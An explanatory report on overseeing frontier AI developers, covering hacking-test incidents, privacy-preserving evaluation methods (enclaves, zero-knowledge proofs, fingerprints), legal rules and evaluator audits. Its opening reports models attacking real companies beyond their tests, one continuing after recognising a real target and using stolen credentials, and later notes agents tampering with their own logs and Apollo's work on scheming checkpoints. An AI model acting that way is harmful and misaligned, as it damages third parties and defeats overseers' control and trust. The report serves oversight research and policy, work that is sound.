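Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities for several developers, ran tests that caused damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) details the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. They began with a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access, which Anthropic had told the models they didn't have.

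- Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
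- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The two companies that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments behind similar disclosures from Meta and OpenAI. So one evaluator's mistake could affect three developers' tests.

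Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular says its logs are full of attacks the models are supposed to make, so attacks they are not supposed to make are hard to spot, and that developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. It also stresses that it has no evidence of a breach at any of its customers. A professor quoted by The Record thought this was probably true but potentially misleading, since the victims were not customers.

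### How the developers responded

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in both sets of incidents on 4 August and announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It was also to set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and to clarify how evaluators should report incidents. OpenAI evidently included reporting because AISI found the problem on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. On 7 August, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to give testing partners recommended security controls.

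Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the company resumed outside hacking tests of unreleased models after pausing them. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests such models with weaker safeguards against hacking to run them without internet access by default and to keep keys outside the test environment. Before a test, the evaluator should confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.

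These precautions are sensible, but they can make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. Anthropic now helps decide whether evaluators of its unreleased models can have that access. This precaution also gives the company some say over how others test its models.

### How strong is the case for restricting access?

The clearest leak of weights through outside researchers came in 2023, when Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against handing out copies, but it doesn't show that researchers would leak a model that stayed on the developer's servers.

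In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The contractor was not an evaluator, but outsiders could get in through an evaluator's account in the same way.

Companies fear that evaluators' staff will take secrets to rivals, but Hurel and colleagues cite no case of this. Their example of someone accused of taking a developer's methods is a former Google employee, whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

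The lack of known cases is only modest reassurance. Very few evaluators have had access to weights or training methods, so few could have leaked them. Incidents also often go unreported, and a company might never learn that a former evaluator had described its methods to a competitor. The record is more informative about shallow access, which many outsiders have had. The known failures there were a careless login, a misplaced set of transcripts and test environments open to the internet.

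Those failures support targeted restrictions, such as spending limits on keys, separate storage for private models' transcripts and closed networks for hacking tests. They don't support withholding activations or training records from an evaluator who reads them on the company's own machines. The summer's damage to outsiders came from agents that could run commands and reach the internet with their safeguards lowered, which didn't require anyone to see a model's internals. Sealed testing, which keeps the model and the evaluator's tools in an environment that neither side can copy from, would address the theft of weights, but it would prevent attacks like the summer's only if it also cut the agents off from the internet.

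## Can an overseer test a model without holding it?

An overseer can learn a lot about a model without having a copy of it. To find out whether a probe detects deception in a model's activations, an evaluator needs only the probe's scores, which a computer inside the company can calculate. The evaluator may need to keep its tests secret too, because a company that sees a test can train its next model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem. Engineers have four main ways to release results without moving the weights.

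| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Prompts and a choice of permitted operations | The activations or scores the developer allows | The developer reads the prompts and could return false numbers |
| Remote execution | The evaluator's code, after the developer reviews it | Results of an agreed kind | Review is slow, and the developer controls the machine |
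| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights from one side, encrypted tests from the other | Results, for whoever the two sides choose | Leaked chip secrets, physical attacks, code that one side can't inspect |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A prompt, and a code that fixes the weights | An answer and a proof that those weights produced it | High computing cost, and the developer still reads the prompt |

### Asking for chosen activations

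A restricted interface is the simplest form of structured access. The evaluator sends a text and specifies a layer, the tokens of interest and an operation. The developer's server checks the request against the evaluator's permissions, runs the model, records the request and returns only the requested numbers.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks evaluation techniques by how much of the model each one needs. Activations from a single layer are enough to train a sparse autoencoder, or a probe that estimates how often the model makes things up. Tracing how a behaviour develops from layer to layer requires activations from more layers. A developer could therefore give an evaluator access to one layer first and add others when the evaluator gives a reason. Starting with one layer would be sensible for lie detection, where Goyal and colleagues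 got most of the benefit from a single hidden layer.

This arrangement protects the developer much better than the evaluator. The developer can read every prompt. It could also return numbers from a different model, and an evaluator who can't inspect the server would have to detect the switch from the numbers alone.

### How much could leave the building?

Developers can also limit how much data leaves their servers each day. For example, a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB. A thief who could send out only 1 GB a day would need 1,000 days to copy it, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The limit has to cover all outgoing traffic together, since a thief using ten accounts with 1 GB each would need only 100 days.

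Activations take up even more space. Llama 3.1 405B computes about two million of them per token, or 2 MB at one byte each. An evaluator who copied them all for a million tokens would export 2 TB of data, twice the size of the weights in this example.

| What the evaluator exports | Per token | For a million tokens | Days at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 126 layers | 2 MB | 2 TB | 2,000 |
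| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | 16 GB | 16 |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 4 MB | 0.004 |

A limit on outgoing data that protects the weights also blocks the bulk export of activations. At 1 GB a day, the evaluator could export activations for about 500 tokens, roughly a page of text. If the developer raised the limit a thousandfold, a thief could take the weights in a day. It is safer to analyze the activations where the model runs and export only a summary. Summaries also reveal less. An outsider can use raw activations to work out the model's width or train an imitation, but can do much less with one score per token.

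*TOPLOC* checks which model produced a text by using a fingerprint, a short summary of the model's internal vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 KB needed to store the vectors directly.

Small outputs can still leak secrets. A 32-byte password fits into eight probe scores, so the developer needs to know how the evaluator's program calculates its summary as well as how big the summary is. An evaluator that receives only scores also can't apply a better probe later, but the developer could solve this by keeping the raw activations on its own machines for a few months.

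### Sending the evaluator's code to the model

With remote execution, the evaluator sends a program to run on the model and gets back the results. The developer supplies a mock, a fake model that accepts the same inputs and produces the same kind of output. The evaluator writes and debugs the program on the mock, then submits it with rules on what it may read and release. The developer reviews the program, runs it on the real model and sends back the result. An evaluator could use this method to fine-tune a model or calculate gradients without seeing its weights.

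The developer's staff can't safely approve the evaluator's code without understanding it, so they need to read it closely. In doing so, they usually learn the evaluator's methods and may see the test questions. The evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the code unchanged and on the right model.

Apollo Research wants to study models during training on machines the developer controls. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo expects that a tendency to scheme may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the final checkpoint, the only one most evaluators test. Apollo would need large amounts of raw chain of thought from intermediate checkpoints, so it proposes strict limits on what leaves the developer's machines. The developer could also run a fixed set of Apollo's tests itself.

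Apollo has already tested intermediate checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint.

### Sealing both sides' secrets in one machine

An evaluator who uses a secure enclave has to trust the machine's owner much less. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use such a machine:

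1. One side starts the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the machine off. The chip creates a new key, encrypts everything in memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops.
2. The machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the evaluation program. The chip signs the hashes. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. Each also supplies a random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
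4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test questions. Each side must also approve the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The hashes are useful only if the evaluator knows what software they stand for. Ideally, all of it is open source and anyone can rebuild an identical copy. But a developer may not want to publish the code that runs its model. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The approved functions are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send data out of the machine. A separate program checks that the hidden code calls only those functions.

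The chip's protection fails if its secrets leak, or if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against. That exclusion matters more when the developer owns the building that houses the chip.

### What the enclave trials have shown

The first trial, in 2024, used no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the small public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring files and running the test accounted for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluators could see the model's whole architecture, which a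 company would want to hide.

The 2026 trial tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, on a single H100 chip with 80 GB of memory. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, evaluated the model with questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. They covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the model's replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

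Trask, Messing and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown, but they did not measure it in the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

The trial also fell short of the full procedure. Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and part of the evidence that the cloud was running properly, although an enclave is mainly meant to remove the need for that kind of trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that future work will address these gaps.

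The public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence and that nobody published a safety score. The evaluators saw only the model's replies, not its internals, so they had black-box access with better privacy. An enclave could run probes and release their scores, but neither trial did this.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. Just storing a trillion weights at 8 bits each would take at least 13 chips like the one in the trial, so the enclave would have to span several machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal details of the model. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved must be online at the same time.

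This kind of test is still in demand. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect it to be most useful for cybersecurity and for government evaluators, whose questions may be highly sensitive. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined to run evaluations with the same software. According to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028.

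AI companies are also interested in enclaves for their own security. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small, trusted program called a loader. A security chip measures each stage of the machine's start-up, and a separate keyserver releases the decryption key only if the measurements are right. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. In June 2025 Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and said the work was at an early stage.

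Anthropic designed this system to protect users' data and its own weights, but overseers could use it too. The company said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own keyservers. If an overseer ran a keyserver, the model could start only on software the overseer had approved.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that will no longer match if the weights change. When an overseer sends a prompt, the company runs the model, records every intermediate number, and uses these to build a proof that the answer follows from the prompt and the committed weights. The overseer can check the proof without the weights.

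Checking is much cheaper than repeating the work because it relies on random tests. Much of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and A × B = C = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies B by them to get (28, 38). Multiplying A by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying C by 2 and 3 also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 239 and the checker would notice. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million.

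The company must not know the random numbers before it commits to its answer, or it could adjust the answer to pass the test. Real systems use more elaborate tests that cover every step of the model and need far less work from the checker. To make the proof zero-knowledge, they also mask its numbers so that it reveals nothing about the weights.

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and 986 seconds to commit to the model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. Even for GPT-2, a proof for 16 tokens takes about 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors, depending on the model's size, according to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

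Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one of them and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 1,024-token texts |
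| Slowdown | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable because each is measured against a different way of running the model. The FlashProve figure comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher. There has still been progress, as Solberg estimates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token.

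At public prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so an audit with 3,000 prompts of that length would cost about $190, which is cheap for an audit. Proving every answer a company sells would be far too expensive, because it would multiply the computing cost of each answer by more than 40. Sable's proofs also leak some information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. For now, Sable therefore suits open-weight models, and FlashProve is the better fit for closed ones.

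Some researchers reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this layer by layer and has been run on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only once. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate numbers of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But sampling gives a weaker guarantee. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass.

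A valid proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, not that the answer is safe. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely continuation of a text. The developer still sees the question, so a proof doesn't keep tests secret. In principle, the same mathematics could prove a probe's score, which would give an overseer a summary of the activations that the company could not fake.

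### Is the tested model the one in use?

An overseer may test one model while the public uses another. Song lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing: switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, shortening the text the model reads, or allowing it less reasoning. Some of these changes could affect safety. Companies can also choose which version to show. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta.

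In the Gemini trial, the enclave's attestation covered the software, from the firmware up to the program that ran the test. It did not establish that the weights Google loaded were the ones it uses to serve customers. To show that, the enclave would have to hash the weights, and Google's production servers would have to attest to the same hash.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a related problem because they need exact whole-number arithmetic, while companies run their models with rounded decimals, which can give slightly different results on different hardware. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove a whole-number version of the model. The most likely next token differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions in FlashProve's version, depending on the text, and at about 14% in Sable's version of Qwen2.5. The proof would be convincing if the company also served the whole-number version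 to customers. Otherwise, it would cover a similar model rather than the one customers use.

Fingerprints may be more practical. *TOPLOC* reports that its fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms, across different types of hardware. The checker needs the weights, but an enclave could hold them and report only whether the fingerprint matches. An overseer could then use fingerprints to check whether a random sample of customers' answers came from the model it had tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* also mentions methods that may detect large changes to a model from its answers alone, but says researchers need to understand their limits better.

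None of this is routine yet. According to noze, the best evidence a company can show an auditor from its live service is a log, and on Amazon's Bedrock service that log is off by default. A match between weights would also not cover the system prompt and safety filters, which can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Is anything missing?

Enclaves and proofs can show that a program processed the supplied data correctly, but not that the company supplied all of it. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for example, had to start with transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Even a perfect proof of how many agents in those transcripts had misbehaved would have been misleading about the agents as a whole.

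Companies could reduce this problem by giving an overseer a hash of each day's logs. If a company later deleted or altered a transcript, the logs would no longer match the hash. The overseer would not need to read the logs until something went wrong. But this works only for events that the company logged, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with some of their own logs as they worked.

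A company could also fail to mention an entire model. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that proof of how a company used its computing power could put an upper limit on the size of any model it had kept from auditors. One early version of such a proof, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove part of the training computation for a 512-token sample, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Llama 3's training data would fill about 29 billion such samples, so an overseer could check only a tiny fraction of them.

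### Questions that nobody wrote down in advance

These tools work best when the overseer knows the question beforehand, as with a standard test of dangerous knowledge before each release. They are less suited to investigations, where the next question depends on the last finding. In the 2024 enclave trial, agreeing on and running one small program took 28 minutes. At that pace, fifty follow-up questions would take more than 23 hours, even without breaks.

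Approving a set of operations instead of a single program would let the evaluator combine them freely, much as hidden code in an enclave can use any function on the approved list. This would suit an evaluator who wants to try many probes on many layers. It would help less with the process reviews that Apollo proposes, in which outsiders examine how a developer responded to each warning sign during training. That evidence consists of decisions, messages and people's memories, so reviewers would need to interview engineers, which a program cannot do.

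An evaluator could also put an AI agent inside the enclave, let it read everything and release only its written report. But the evaluator couldn't check the agent's work against the transcripts, as the investigators at OpenAI could when they used AI agents as readers. A written report can also reveal secrets that a yes or no can't, so the developer would want to read it before it left the enclave, and would again be deciding what to redact.

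## Which rules bind an overseer, and who checks that they are kept?

Enclaves and proofs are still rare, so most overseers read a developer's confidential material directly. Laws and contracts govern what they may collect, who may see it and when they must destroy it. Statutes set these rules for European and American officials, while private evaluators largely write their own. Outside checks on compliance are scarce for all of them.

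### What European officials may request and keep

Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds the authorities that apply the Act, including the Commission. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They must also protect trade secrets, including source code.

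How much information is strictly necessary depends partly on whether the Commission can trust a company's own selection. If the Commission wanted to know how many of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack, the smallest request would be for a list of those agents. But OpenAI's first selection for its outside investigators was unrepresentative, so the Commission could reasonably ask for all the transcripts. It would struggle to justify asking for the model's training data, which has no bearing on how many agents joined.

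According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act never defines "strictly necessary," and the phrase sets too high a threshold for regulators. The concern is fair for an office with few staff, since a company could dispute every request. But the article also allows requests that officials need to use their powers, and Article 92 expressly extends those powers to source code. Until a court interprets the phrase, both regulators and companies can argue that it supports their position.

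The duty to delete has no fixed deadline. The Commission would need its evidence at least until the Court of Justice had ruled on any fine, which can take years. After that it would have to delete transcripts that might have helped it judge the company's next model. Article 78 doesn't require the Commission to prove to the company that it has deleted the data.

Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states may also share a company's confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. The article gives the company no veto. EU officials must keep business secrets even after they leave their jobs. A company harmed by a leak can sue the EU for damages, but it would first have to learn of the leak and trace its source.

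### What American officials risk

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. A tester at CAISI, the government institute that examines unreleased models, could face prosecution for describing a developer's training methods to a friend.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act. They can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information if they learn of the plan in time. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Federal Trade Commission has further duties under its own statute, and a company can ask for its documents back after an investigation.

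American law concentrates on disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't limit how much officials collect or set a deadline for deleting it, so an official who collected far more than an evaluation needed but disclosed none of it would not violate the Act. The Federal Records Act prohibits agencies from destroying records except on an approved schedule.

The Act doesn't generally apply to private evaluators, who are bound by their contracts and ordinary trade secret law. A 2016 federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It could protect an evaluator's employee who reported evidence of fraud, but the protection is less certain for one who reported a dangerous model, because building such a model may not be illegal.

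### When the evidence is about people

Transcripts may contain a user's name, job or illness. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies to the evaluator as well as the developer, and a similar regulation covers the Commission.

An evaluator that wanted to study how a chatbot treats distressed users would need a legal ground for handling their conversations. A regulator can usually rely on a statute, but a private evaluator would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the users' interest in privacy. The new use must also be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the conversations. The evaluator may take no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent.

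Excluding customer data avoids most of these problems. METR's terms at Anthropic leave it out, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that otherwise asks for the same access as highly privileged employees, accepts that exception. But evaluators then can't see how a model behaves with real customers and have to rely on the company's searches of its logs, an arrangement a New York judge declined to impose on the news publishers.

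Several questions remain open:

- Does removing names take a transcript outside the GDPR? In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about coded comments sent to a consulting firm, that the answer for the recipient depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. An evaluator working inside a company, near the systems that link accounts to names, might find that easier than one working outside.
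- Are a model's weights personal data? Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data. Later that year the board of European data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. If a model fails that test, an evaluator holding a copy holds personal data too.
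- May an evaluator keep transcripts so that others can check its results? The GDPR allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards, but it is unclear whether a confidential safety review counts as research.

### How METR guards developers' secrets

METR, the nonprofit with the deepest access so far, published an outline of its own confidentiality policy in February 2026. The policy has six levels, from public information to material that only one project team may see. It covers METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as its access to models.

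When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its replies. They work from a secret copy of METR's code that other staff can't open.

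The policy lists easy ways to reveal secrets by accident, including calendar titles that appear on meeting room displays, poor soundproofing and bets on public prediction markets. Denials can also reveal secrets. If a METR employee says that METR has no access to one company's new model and then declines to answer about another's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the second. New staff practise answering such questions in mock interviews, and METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

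Staff also must not base comments about a developer on non-public information. They may repeat a published result, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability. This protects developers, but a researcher who saw something alarming would have to get it into an official METR publication before discussing it in public. In an organisation as small as METR, separating teams also leaves few colleagues who can check an evaluation's raw evidence.

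METR enforces most of this itself. It takes advice from outside security experts and runs security tests and audits at least once a year.

### Checking an access log

A fuller audit of an overseer would examine what its staff did with their access. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator study whether one model sabotages its own work. The agreement covers three named researchers and runs from 1 to 30 June. The evaluator plans to read 500 transcripts and must delete all the data by 31 July. In August, an auditor checks the log to see whether each person who used the data had permission, why they wanted it, whether they needed that much, and whether it has been deleted.

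| Log entry | Authority | Purpose | Necessity | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June: Ana opens 40 transcripts | Yes | Sabotage study | Yes, part of the sample | Done on 20 July |
| 9 June: Ben downloads 12,000 transcripts | Yes | Sabotage study | No, the plan needed 500 | Server copy deleted, laptop copy remains |
| 14 June: Dev opens one transcript | No, the agreement doesn't name him | Fixing a software fault for Ana | Perhaps; a dummy file might have done | Done on 20 July |
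| 22 June: Chloe searches for a journalist's name | Yes | None recorded | Impossible to judge | Nothing saved |
| 5 July: Ana reopens three transcripts | No, the agreement had expired | Checking a figure in the report | Yes | Done on 20 July |

Only Ana's first entry meets every requirement. Her July entry broke the agreement but probably harmed nobody, and the two sides could have prevented the breach by extending the dates. Chloe's search is the most worrying, and ordinary security controls would have allowed it because she had permission to read the transcripts.

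The auditor couldn't fill in this table from a typical access log. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* says its system logs record a connection's source and destination addresses, the username and the time. Comparing those fields with the agreement would reveal Dev's visit and Ana's late one, but not how much Ben downloaded or why Chloe searched. To check Chloe's search, the auditor would need the evaluator to record a reason for each access, and would need to know enough about the research to judge whether the reason was good. The evaluator would also have to log deletions and keep the log after the transcripts are gone.

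METR reviews users' permissions every quarter and removes a departing employee's access within three days. If someone moved to another project and kept an old permission by mistake, the review might not catch it for up to three months.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The METR document is a SOC 2 report, a common type of security audit in the software industry that follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The organisation describes its system and the rules and technical barriers it relies on, called controls, and an accounting firm judges those controls against general criteria.

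In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, by checking samples of records. In the invented case, the evaluator's Type I auditor would look for a rule limiting access to named staff and a system able to enforce it. A Type II auditor might sample the June log and find Dev in it. Neither would check whether Ben needed 12,000 transcripts unless the evaluator had adopted a control covering that.

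METR has a Type I report, signed by Insight Assurance in December 2025, that covers the design of its controls on 1 August of that year. The auditors concluded that the controls would give reasonable assurance if they "operated effectively", but didn't test whether they did.

METR's SOC 2 report covers only security, one of the standard's five categories. It omits availability, processing integrity, privacy and confidentiality. Confidentiality, which includes disposing of confidential information, is the closest match to what developers worry about. The report also covers only the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, and excludes developers' sandboxes, accounts not used for production, and Amazon's hosting services.

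The theft of METR's key in March 2026 began on a researcher's personal server, which was not part of that platform, so a Type II report with the same scope could also have missed it. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on outside machines and added a formal security review for researchers who want to put an app online. Its August account of the incidents still mentions only the Type I certification.

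A SOC 2 report is useful evidence that an evaluator takes security seriously, but it does not establish that the evaluator asked only for what it needed or used what it received only as agreed.

### A standard written by evaluators

Outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Governments have begun to write shared guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the EU, issued its first best practice document for third-party evaluators, who can choose whether to follow it.

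Evaluators' main effort to set rules for themselves is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. METR staff contributed to the text of AEF-1. Some of the organisations that most need the standard therefore helped write it, which is common in young professions but makes outside criticism more important.

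The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has set out how it applies AEF-1. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and reports when its access was too limited for a sound judgement. It refuses funding that depends on its results and discloses any other funding. It chooses its own methods and controls its conclusions. Developers can flag confidential business information for removal, but can't have findings removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone make a biological weapon, and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

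These rules mostly protect the evaluator's independence from the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they don't do even that well. The checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they left such a job last month or are considering an offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

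In METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR also disclosed that one evaluator had a job offer from Anthropic, although the checklist didn't require this. A researcher who had left OpenAI joined METR and worked on its report covering OpenAI, and the checklist in that report doesn't mention the earlier job.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work. Bak-Coleman notes that no public evidence shows Anthropic controls Goodfire.

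A strict ban on recent ties would be hard to apply because many experts in the field have worked for the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman cites a milder rule from two American heart associations, under which a panel member with a conflict of interest may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain a company's systems but not write the conclusions. Evaluators would still hope to be invited back, a conflict that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address.

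The standard also has no enforcer. Evaluators fill in the checklist about themselves, and the AI Evaluator Forum's own letter says that such conditions should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced".

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much to rely on it, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
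|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed as a minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a view of the whole company's risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
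| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's current terms at Anthropic seem closer to AAL-2 than any arrangement available when the scale was published. The OpenAI assessments, which each cover a few agreed questions, look more like AAL-1. Labelling each assessment with its level would help readers who see both described as "independent assessment". But the levels grade only what an audit can establish about the developer, so a company could pass an AAL-4 audit by a firm that mishandled the company's data.

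*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation for auditors, with tiered certificates for different specialities, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

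Other proposals address how evaluators are funded. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Either plan would make an evaluator's income depend less on its findings, but evaluators would still depend on developers for access.

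### Does inspecting auditors work?

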